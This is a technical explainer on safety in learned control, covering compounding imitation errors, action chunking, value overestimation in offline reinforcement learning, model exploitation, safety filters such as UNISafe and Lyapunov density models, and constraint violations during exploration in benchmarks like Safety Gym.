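A natural remedy is to use imitation only on systems that settle down by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this is not enough. They consider systems with a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. For some constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, the distance between them must satisfy

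|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C · ρ^t · |x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ C · ρ^(t−k) · |u(k) − u′(k)|

where the sum covers the steps k from 1 to t. The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. They require this both of the system alone and of the closed loop with the expert in control. The expert is also smooth and uses no randomness, and the learner sees n demonstrations but does not know the dynamics.

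They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can imitate the expert with a small average error ε_n in the states the expert visits. When the learned policy takes control, however, its extra cost on at least one problem in the family is at least

c · min(1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(M · L²))

Here c is a constant, L limits how steeply the policy's output can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The second term in the brackets caps the guaranteed growth.

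The result covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state and add either no random noise or the same noise in every state. These include an ordinary smooth neural network that outputs one action at a time. The result holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, even if the learner knows the reward for every state. If the system is unstable without the expert and the state has enough dimensions, the error can grow like 2^T up to a fixed ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

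### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations are identical but which need opposite corrections. The state has two parts, p and q, and the policy can push each of them. With the values that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their simulations, p changes as follows:

System 1: p(t+1) = 1.125 · p(t) + 0.1875 · q(t) + push

System 2: p(t+1) = −0.969 · p(t) + 0.1875 · q(t) + push

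Both systems are stable without external input. In system 1, p grows on its own, but it also drives q in the opposite direction, and q then pulls p back.

In both systems, the expert cancels the influence of q with a push of −0.1875 · q. The demonstrations near the origin have p = 0 throughout, so they show this push but not how the expert would respond to p. The learner has to copy the push, which in system 1 removes the pull that kept p under control. The policy then has to correct p without any data on how to do so.

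Near zero, a smooth policy is almost linear, so its response to p is roughly k · p for some number k. Each step then multiplies p by 1.125 + k in system 1 and by −0.969 + k in system 2. For p to shrink, k must be below −0.125 in system 1 and above −0.031 in system 2. No k meets both conditions, and the best compromise lets p grow by about 4.7% a step in each system.

An error must exist before it can grow, so some runs start in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The small error there makes p nonzero, and p then grows. A learner could avoid this growth by not copying the push against q, but it would then make a sizeable error immediately, which is why the formula has a ceiling.

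Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of system 1, using 8,192 demonstrations, and ran them for up to 32 steps. As training went on, the error on demonstrations not used in training fell, while the deviation in actual runs rose. A designer who watched only the demonstration error would have kept training and made the controller worse. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the longer runs, because the system damped the random disturbances while the learned policies amplified their own errors.

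The proof and simulations show that a stable machine, a stable expert and a small test error do not guarantee good behaviour. They do not show how often real robots behave like this system, which was designed to be difficult.

### Policies that escape the result

The restriction to smooth policies that look only at the present state matters. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler system that multiplies a deviation x by either ρ or −ρ, and the learner does not know which. If ρ = 1.1, a policy can alternate between the corrections −1.1x and +1.1x. One cancels the deviation exactly and the other multiplies its size by 2.2, so a deviation of 0.01 reaches at most 0.022 before it disappears. A policy with a memory can do something similar by inferring the sign from the result of its first action.

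A policy can also choose between the two corrections at random at each step. After ten steps, the deviation has disappeared with probability 1,023/1,024. Otherwise, it is more than 2,600 times its original size. That may be acceptable if a bad run does limited harm, but it is a poor choice when a large deviation means a crash.

If the dynamics are known, the learner can also avoid the difficulty by rejecting every policy that would make the closed loop unstable. Better data removes the difficulty too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in every direction, plain imitation works for smooth policies, even on a system that is unstable without the expert. The bound on the extra cost then grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. But such data would have to include states that a good expert tends to avoid.

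### Sending several actions at once

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy reads the state once, plans several actions and carries them out before reading the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunking can stop errors from compounding. In a stable system, a deviation shrinks as long as the policy does not react to it badly, and a policy that reads the state less often has fewer chances to react.

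For example, suppose a bad reaction at the start of each chunk triples the deviation, which then shrinks by 10% a step. A chunk of 11 steps leaves 3 × 0.9^11, or 94%, of the original deviation, so the deviation shrinks toward zero over successive chunks. If the bad reaction multiplies the deviation by 6, the chunk needs 18 steps. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of this multiplier, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. They prove that, with long enough chunks, the total error in use is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the run.

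The theorem assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that the planned actions would stabilise a hypothetical version of the system, which may differ from the real one. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce the second condition in their experiments, but chunking still helped. On a six-dimensional version of Simchowitz and colleagues' system, every network reached a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy chose one action at a time, and chunking reduced this growth.

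They also tested chunking on a simulated robot arm with a difficult tool-hanging task. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, up to a point. Planning a long sequence but carrying out only its first action helped much less, so the improvement came mainly from acting without feedback. The arm suited this approach because a fast low-level controller kept it close to the commanded positions. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

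Chunking also prevents a controller from reacting to changes that happen during a chunk. The longest chunks in the arm experiment had 32 actions, executed at 20 a second, so the arm moved for 1.6 seconds without feedback. A car at 20 m/s travels 32 m in that time, more than its braking distance, and it would not respond to anything that moved into its path.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each of the expert's actions before the machine carries it out, while collecting training data. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the recordings contain examples of recovery, but nobody has to work out the right response by hand. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection and never puts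 the learned policy in control during training.

Two details matter:

- The recording must contain the action that the expert chose, without the noise. Otherwise the policy learns to imitate the disturbance.
- Some runs must have no noise at all. In a system with many dimensions, random disturbances almost always push the state some distance away from the expert's normal path, so noisy runs alone may contain almost no data on the path itself. The theorem uses half of each.

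Under these conditions, the bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to T. The expert must be able to stabilise the system, and the expert, the learned policy and the dynamics must all be smooth, which excludes some machines that make and break contact with objects. The noise does not have to reach every possible state, because a policy's errors enter the system through its actions, as the noise does, and the directions in which errors grow fastest are therefore also the ones in which the noise provides the most data.

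On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise greatly improved the learned policies, enough to match DAgger. Recording the noisy actions instead of the expert's own was catastrophic at the highest noise level. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection reliably improved performance, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies were so poor.

The noise can itself cause failures. The humanoid's runs ended whenever it fell, and Zhang and colleagues set the highest noise level so that they still collected 80% of the possible steps. A real car cannot be allowed to crash during demonstrations, so the noise would have to be weak enough for the expert to recover every time. The recordings would then contain no examples of recovery from larger errors.

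## How optimisation exploits errors in learned models and values

An imitation policy leaves its training data by accident, as small errors build up. A program that searches for the action with the highest estimated score tends to leave its data more systematically. Because it selects for high estimates, it picks overestimated actions more often than underestimated ones. Estimates are also least reliable for actions that aren't in the data, so the search tends to pick those actions.

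### Picking the highest of many estimates

Suppose a controller can choose among 100 equally good actions. It estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The controller picks the action with the highest estimate, which overestimates that action's value by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 actions and about 3.2 with 1,000. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the overestimate. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise finds that more actions and noisier estimates both increase the overestimate.

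The highest estimate can be biased upward even when the errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) considers m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. It proves that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For 100 actions and C = 1, this minimum is only about 0.1, and it occurs when 99 estimates are 0.1 too high and the last is almost 10 too low. The bias also nearly disappears when one action is better than the rest by much more than the typical error, because the controller would pick that action anyway.

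### How one overestimate spreads

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a (the x and u of earlier formulas). It is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q-value. To train the estimates, the program takes a recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

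r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ possible in s′. The target therefore depends on the program's own estimates for the next state. The data must contain s′, but they need not contain the action that gives the maximum.

Suppose the logs come from a driver who always brakes 30 m from the lorry, and that braking there has a true value of 10. No log shows the car accelerating at that point. The network has to extrapolate, and it happens to give accelerating a value of 50. If the rewards on the approach are zero and γ is 0.99, the error spreads backwards:

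1. One step before the 30 m point, the target is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, when the true value is 9.9.
2. Two steps before, it is 49.0 instead of 9.8.
3. Ten steps before, with the lorry still 50 m away, it is 45.2 instead of 9.0.

These earlier values are for actions that the driver did take, so even good data on an action do not protect its value from the error. Training also never lowers the estimate of 50, because no recorded step begins with accelerating at 30 m. An online learner would eventually try accelerating there, crash and lower the estimate.

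Small errors can add up in the same way. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show that a learned value contains the discounted sum of the errors left by the updates along the way. If each update adds the same bias b, the total is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

which is 100b at γ = 0.99. A bias of 2.5 per update would therefore grow to 250. If no reward exceeds 1, even a perfect policy can earn only 100.

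Double Q-learning reduces the bias that comes from noise. It keeps two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and taking its value from the other. If the errors are independent, an action overvalued by chance in one set gets an unbiased value from the other. In practice the errors are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, a common neural-network version, removes only part of the bias. Fujimoto and colleagues instead used the lower of two estimates, which greatly reduced overestimation on simulated robots. This can make values too low, but they consider that less harmful than overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low values, so the error does not spread.

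### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the maximum favours overestimates, as it does online, but can also select an action that the dataset doesn't contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated the effect in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, using a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They trained two controllers simultaneously with the same algorithm and recordings, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The controller that acted could try the actions it overestimated and learn from the results.

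Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found that better data did not solve the problem. A controller trained on an expert's recordings soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and it failed to learn the task. Adding more expert data did not help either. On HalfCheetah, the controller's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous.

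Both groups responded by restricting the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained a network to propose such actions and chose the best among them. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues allowed any action that the earlier controller took with more than a minimum probability, without requiring the new policy to take it equally often. That freedom helps when the earlier controller acted almost at random, because copying its frequencies would produce another nearly random policy. Neither method can find a good action that the earlier controller never came close to taking.

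Another remedy is to make the values pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form, which subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from each estimate. The penalty is small where the data contain many examples and large where they contain few. Suppose it is 20/√n for n recorded examples, and 100 if there are none:

| Action 30 m from the lorry | Examples | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
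|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 400 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Brake more gently at first | 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The penalty rules out accelerating, but it also rules out gentler braking, even if that is the better action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the guarantee for this method depends on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, rather than every possible state and action. The survey counts this as pessimism's main advantage, but a designer seldom knows whether the data cover the best policy well enough.

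Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not require counting examples. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add a term to the training loss that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. They prove that, if this term has a large enough weight, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The proof covers tables of values, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

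They also compared estimated and actual returns for Hopper on three datasets. Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates, the usual protection against overestimation, still gave estimates that were far too high.

| Dataset | Error, lowest of 2 networks | Error, lowest of 20 networks | Error, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality controller | +26 trillion | +885,000 | −7 |
| Mixed data from training | +15 million | +2,470 | −11 |
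| Medium-quality and expert controllers | +3.7 million | +24,050 | −43 |

CQL's advantage in actual performance was largest when the data came from several controllers. On a mixture of random and expert data for Hopper, it scored 110.5, while no other method exceeded 11.1. With data from a single controller, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods.

These papers shaped the methods in use today, but *SMAC* (2026) still describes value errors on unseen actions as the main problem for offline learning. Most methods still keep the policy close to the data, leave the policy's own actions out of the target, or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a variation that computes the target from actions with less uncertain values.

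### Planning with a learned model

A program can also learn the dynamics from data and use them to plan. In model predictive control, the program simulates many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first action and then plans again. A sequence may score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) calls the failures caused by such errors model exploitation.

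In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model to predict camera images of a small simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When they simulated a path into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. A planner looking for a short route could therefore send the car straight through the area.

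One remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where examples are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the planner can subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the predicted reward. This penalises uncertain plans without forbidding them. If the multiple is 0.5, a disagreement of 4 lowers the predicted reward by 2, and the planner will still choose the plan if its predicted gain is 10.

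### Data-enabled predictive control

This fault can occur without a neural network. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) plans directly from recordings of a system's inputs and outputs. It relies on the fact that, in a linear system, any weighted sum of possible trajectories is also a possible trajectory. DeePC cuts the recordings into short overlapping pieces and combines them in a weighted sum whose start must match what the system has just done. The rest of the sum is the prediction, and DeePC chooses the weights that give the best predicted result.

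Real systems are seldom linear over their whole range. Suppose the recordings show a car slowing at 1 m/s² with the brake pedal at 10% and at 2 m/s² with it at 20%. A linear prediction gives 10 m/s² for full braking, enough to stop from 20 m/s in 20 m. If the tyres allow only 8 m/s², a car that starts braking 22 m from the lorry will hit it at about 6.9 m/s.

Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2025), in *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation*, tested this on a simulated system with two state variables and random noise. One of the nonlinear terms was one-ninth of the square of a state variable. When the variable is 0.5, this term adds only 0.03 per step, which the noise easily hides, but when it is 5, the term adds 2.8. In each of 100 runs, they recorded 200 steps under a simple controller and then let DeePC take over. They counted a run as unstable if the output went beyond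 ±50 within 100 steps, and all 100 runs with standard DeePC were unstable.

They then added a penalty for moving away from the recorded data, based on the Mahalanobis distance, which extends counting standard deviations to several variables. For example, if recorded speeds averaged 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, a speed of 26 m/s is three standard deviations away and receives a penalty of 3² = 9. With this change, only 2% of the runs were unstable.

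The experiment shows that the fault can be severe, but it used a single small system that the researchers chose to illustrate it. The penalty does not guarantee stability, and it keeps the new controller's behaviour close to that of the old one, which may perform poorly. Ramadan and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it gradually while watching for unsafe behaviour. This is a slower form of exploration and works only if someone notices the danger in time to respond.

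### Keeping the whole trajectory near the data

A limit on unfamiliar actions can fail in the same way as a safety check that looks only one step ahead, because the next state may be familiar even though every path from it leads to states outside the training data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues address this with a Lyapunov density model, named after the Lyapunov functions that control theorists use to prove stability.

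The method starts from the density P(s, a), which measures how common a state and action are in the training data. It then gives each state and action the score

G(s, a) = min over future actions of the largest −log P along the trajectory

The score therefore depends on the least familiar point the controller must pass through, even on the best route. To compute it, a program starts with G = −log P and repeatedly replaces each score with the larger of −log P(s, a) and the lowest G available in the next state.

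Suppose action A has a density of 0.3 but leads unavoidably to a point with a density of 0.001. Action B has a density of 0.1, and the controller can stay at that level afterwards. If the minimum allowed density is 0.05, a one-step check accepts both actions and may rank A higher. The Lyapunov density model gives A a score of −ln 0.001, or 6.9, and B a score of −ln 0.1, or 2.3. The limit is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, so the model accepts only B.

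Checking densities over a longer plan does not fully solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the planner's actions make it impossible to avoid an unfamiliar region just beyond the horizon, even though the planner has the exact dynamics and density. If a Lyapunov density model is exact and the dynamics are deterministic, every acceptable action can be followed by others that keep the density above the minimum forever.

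In practice a program must learn G from the same data, and Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, acknowledges that the learned version can itself suffer from distributional shift. This weakens the guarantee, and the discount factor in the error analysis weakens it further over time. At γ = 0.99, a minimum density of 0.05 falls to about 0.0003 after 100 steps, before counting any other error.

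Kang, Gradu and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on a simulated lunar lander, the Hopper robot and a simulated patient whose blood glucose the controller had to regulate. Each task used a planner with a dynamics model learned from fixed data. The planner rarely succeeded without any restriction. Limits based on density or on disagreement between models helped, but the Lyapunov density model gave the highest rewards on all three tasks.

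The comparison used the best threshold for each method, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. A designer who finds the right threshold by trial may have to let the robot fall first. The results also depend on how the data were collected. For a system that spirals outwards on its own, data from mostly small random actions leave only a tiny region where a controller can stay near dense data, while recordings of a stabilising controller leave a much larger one. Staying near the training data does not guarantee safety, since the data may include crashes and a model can be wrong even about common situations.

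### Treating uncertainty as failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy combine a limit on uncertainty with a direct check for failure. Their method, UNISafe, is a safety filter, or shield, that checks the actions another policy proposes and replaces any that appear to lead to failure. Its neural network compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state z, and a learned model predicts how z will change.

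The filter needs a margin ℓ(z), which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. From this it computes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where the maximum is over the actions available in z. V is the smallest margin on the best available path, so a negative value means that the model predicts an unavoidable failure. In effect, the filter estimates the losing set. If the proposed action leads to a state where V is too low, the filter substitutes the action that keeps V as high as possible.

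A model that predicts an impossible escape would make V too high. To prevent this, UNISafe trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. This separates disagreement caused by missing data from randomness that all the networks predict. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the transition as a failure, whatever the main model predicts, and V then steers the robot away from it in advance.

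The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of training. For a robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, they used 30 such recordings. They scored each recording by the 90th percentile of its disagreement values and set the threshold at the 28th lowest score. A new run from the same distribution has at least a 90% chance of staying at or below the threshold on at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how often the filter misses a dangerous step.

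In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL adapted to estimate safety | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Learned model, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

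UNISafe halved the failures, but one run in five still failed. The drawback was greater with a policy trained by imitation, where failures fell from 44% to 15% but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%. CQL's weaker result suggests that pessimism about returns does not directly make a controller safe. Seo and colleagues explain that this pessimism distorts the values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

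They also tested a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty of the kind described above, with a multiple of 0.5. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when they changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Adding UNISafe reduced these figures to 26% and 36%.

On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had each knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty, but in only 8% with UNISafe. The block arrangement was the same as in training, and the fixed sequences could not respond to the filter's corrections as a person or a working policy would. The researchers do not claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. If even the replacement action is too uncertain, an extended version of the filter stops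 the robot, which is useful only if stopping is safe.

The benefit of accounting for uncertainty also depends on how many failures the training data contain. In the simulated car experiment, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 safe trajectories with different numbers of random ones. With 50 random trajectories, accounting for uncertainty raised the filter's accuracy from 84% to 93%. With 500, the filter reached 97% with or without accounting for uncertainty, because the data contained enough crashes for the model to predict them. For the Jenga robot, collecting such data meant recording 90 failures on the real machine.

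## How exploration reaches unsafe states

A controller that learns online can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and recording the result. But if the action leads into the losing set, the correction can't prevent failure in that run. Every exploration method makes the controller take some actions whose results are uncertain, and near the losing set, a single such action can lead into it.

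### One late decision

Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s and its policy brakes fully from a gap of 26 m, which stops it 1 m short of the lorry. The program explores with epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.05. For simplicity, assume the only actions are full braking and coasting, so the car coasts at random on 2.5% of ticks.

While the car brakes fully, its spare 1 m stays the same. A tick of coasting uses up the distance the car covers in 0.1 s, which is 2 m at 20 m/s and 1 m at 10 m/s. At any speed above 10 m/s, a single tick of coasting therefore puts the car in the losing set. The car makes 13 decisions above that speed, and the chance that it coasts on at least one of them is

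1 − 0.975^13 ≈ 28%

If the car coasts on the first decision, it hits the lorry two seconds later, as in the earlier example. If it coasts on the thirteenth, at 10.4 m/s, it touches the lorry 12 ticks later at 0.8 m/s. A program that checked only the last few actions for the mistake would find nothing but full braking.

A policy that starts braking 30 m from the lorry can coast for two time steps and still stop in time. But if the reward favours short journeys, training moves the braking point closer, which leaves less distance to recover from random actions.

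### Noise, novelty and optimism

When actions can take any value, programs often explore by adding Gaussian noise, a normally distributed random number, to each action. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained most of their controllers this way in *CRAX*, a comparison of safe-learning methods on simulated robots. A network set the amount of noise in each state.

Even small noise can be dangerous when a machine is at its physical limit. The car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s², so when the policy commands full braking, half of the noise has no effect and the other half weakens the braking. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the average braking falls to 7.6 m/s² and the average stopping distance rises to about 26.3 m. A car that starts braking at 26 m then usually hits the lorry at low speed, even though no single error was large.

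A novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It might be 10/√n for a state that the controller has visited n times, which gives 10 points for the first visit and 0.5 for the 400th. A policy that brakes in good time almost never reaches a gap of 10 m at 20 m/s, so the bonus for that state stays high. The bonus therefore rewards the controller for heading towards such states, whereas random noise leads it there only by accident.

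An optimistic controller scores each action by the highest value that is plausible given the data. It therefore adds the uncertainty penalties from the earlier example to the estimates, whereas pessimistic offline learning subtracts them. The scores become 11 for full braking, 22 for gentler braking and 150 for accelerating, so the controller accelerates towards the lorry. Optimism is efficient in a simulator, because each trial either finds a better action or rules out a bad one.

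*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls optimistic planning a principled way to balance exploring against using what the controller already knows. But when every trial has to be safe, the planner can choose only among policies that are safe under the worst model consistent with the data, and these may not include the best policy at first.

### How small risks add up

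If a controller has a probability p of failing at each step, its chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For p = 1/10,000 and T = 10,000, this is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

At ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes.

| Steps | Time at ten decisions a second | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 63% |
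| 50,000 | 1.4 hours | 99.3% |

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, but real risks tend to cluster. Suppose one road in a hundred is icy, and the car has a 1% chance of failing at each step on an icy road and no chance on other roads. The average risk per step on a randomly chosen road is again 1 in 10,000. But if the car spends all 10,000 steps on the same road, its chance of failing is only 1%, because 99 roads in 100 are harmless.

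Even if failures at different steps are not independent, the chance of a failure in T steps is at most T times the average risk per step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots for 10 million steps or more in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For 10 million steps, an average risk of 1 in a billion per step is low enough to guarantee that the chance of any failure is at most 1%. Tomilin and colleagues used 500 million steps, for which a risk of 1 in 50 billion per step gives the same guarantee.

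### Why a crash penalty comes too late

Until the first crash, a program that learns only from the rewards it receives will follow the same policy whether the penalty for crashing is 1,000 points or a million.

The first crash may also teach the program very little. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table of values and updates one entry after each step, so a crash lowers only the value of the last action before the impact. The next such crash can lower the value of the action before that, and so on. If the car coasts at 26 m, the last action comes 20 steps later, so it takes at least 21 crashes to lower the value of coasting there. Neural networks and stored experience can speed this up. A controller with an accurate model can avoid even the first crash by predicting it, but somebody has to supply that model or the data to learn it.

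The right penalty is also hard to choose because the effect of one penalty can vary greatly between tasks, as Tomilin and colleagues found. They assigned a cost to unsafe behavior in each task, such as breaking a speed limit or touching a hazard, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per run stayed below 25. One method subtracted the cost from the reward. This reduced the final cost from 1,153 to 1 for a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, but only from 228 to 151 for a robot pushing a block past hazards, and from 461 to 418 on the hardest version of that task.

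### Limits on average cost

Ray and colleagues propose specifying reward and safety separately. The learning algorithm maximises the expected return while keeping the expected total safety cost of a run at or below a limit. In their experiments, each unsafe step added 1 to the cost and the limit was 25 for a run of 1,000 steps, so a policy could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe situations on average and still meet the limit.

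Because the limit applies to an average, it also permits rare disasters. If a crash counted as 1,000 toward the limit and nothing else counted, a limit of 25 would allow a crash in one run out of 40. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the constraint does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

A limit of zero would in principle rule out crashes, since costs cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out. But a program has to estimate the average from a finite number of runs. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has a 99% chance of finding no crash.

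Many programs enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. They train the controller on reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In Tomilin and colleagues' version, λ starts at zero and rises only after the average cost exceeds the limit, so the controller is not penalized for hazards at first. Ray and colleagues point out that methods which learn without a model or stored experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

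### Forgetting disasters

A controller that trains on stored recent experience can learn to avoid crashes and then start crashing again, because its success removes crashes from its training data. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) named this problem after Sisyphus, the figure in Greek myth whose boulder rolls back down every time he pushes it uphill. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and often trains on a store of recent steps.

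1. Early crashes enter the store, and training lowers the values of the actions that led to them.
2. The policy improves and stops crashing. New, safe steps gradually push the old crashes out of the store.
3. Training continues to adjust the network's weights to fit the safe steps. Because the same weights also determine the values near a crash, those values drift, and no example in the store corrects them.
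4. When the values have risen far enough, the policy goes back to the dangerous states and crashes.

A table of values does not have this problem, because changing one entry does not change the others. Keeping every past step does not fix the problem in a network, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the data. Some researchers still store only recent steps. In some of their experiments, Tomilin and colleagues kept the latest million steps from 2,048 parallel simulations, fewer than 500 from each.

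Lipton and colleagues used a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the problem. The player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1, and each move goes 0.01 to the left or right, plus a random error of similar size. The reward at each step is the player's position, so it is highest just before the right-hand edge, where the player falls off. Moving left above a certain position and right below it solves the game. The DQN soon learned a good policy, but with more training it collapsed into always moving right. On the cart-pole, it kept failing at a steady rate.

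One remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates F(s), the probability that a state s will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program permanently saves the states that came just before it in a separate store, which supplies half of the second network's training examples. The program subtracts λF(s′) from the usual target for the Q-value, where s′ is the next state and λ here is a fixed weight.

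With k = 5, every intrinsic-fear controller stopped falling off the slope within 14 runs, but the same setting was unreliable on the cart-pole. In the bad runs, the second network signalled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late for the controller to prevent it, so Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20.

Showing the DQN its old catastrophes more often did not help. In three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised the scores. It reduced the lives lost in Asteroids but made little difference to them in Seaquest, perhaps because the controller was trading lives for points.

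These early results come from simple games and concern repeated catastrophes. The second network must learn from examples of catastrophes, so it cannot prevent the first one. Lipton and colleagues prove that the method reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states, but they do not prove a limit on the number of catastrophes.

### Violations counted during training

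OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced the simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues used. The tasks measure whether controllers obey safety constraints while they are still learning. Robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles and dangerous areas, and the layout changes at the start of every run.

Ray and colleagues recommend counting every unsafe step during training, including those within the limit they set. Even a training run that meets this limit on average can contain 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million. They compared PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored unsafe steps, with three methods designed to stay within the limit. They averaged the results over 18 tasks and scaled them so that PPO's score was 1.

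| Method | Final return | Unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, a related algorithm, with adjustable penalty | 0.331 | 0.265 |

The adjustable penalties removed about three quarters of the unsafe steps, but the final policies lost at least about two thirds of the return. Constrained policy optimisation, which calculates a new penalty at each update, kept more of the return but failed to meet the limit on almost every task.

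Tomilin and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark partly on a successor to Safety Gym. For four methods, they measured how far the average cost went above its limit during training on the easiest version of each of eight tasks. Three methods exceeded the cost limit while learning to control a humanoid with a speed limit, although all four were within the cost limit at the end of training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the cost limit but barely learned the task, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO with an adjustable penalty.

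The P3O method learned fastest on average and also had the most violations. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the limit. All four methods clearly exceeded the limit in the block-pushing task and in a task where a robot had to circle a point without leaving a marked area. No method ever exceeded it on two other tasks, but we can learn little about the safety methods from those results because ordinary PPO also finished within the limit.

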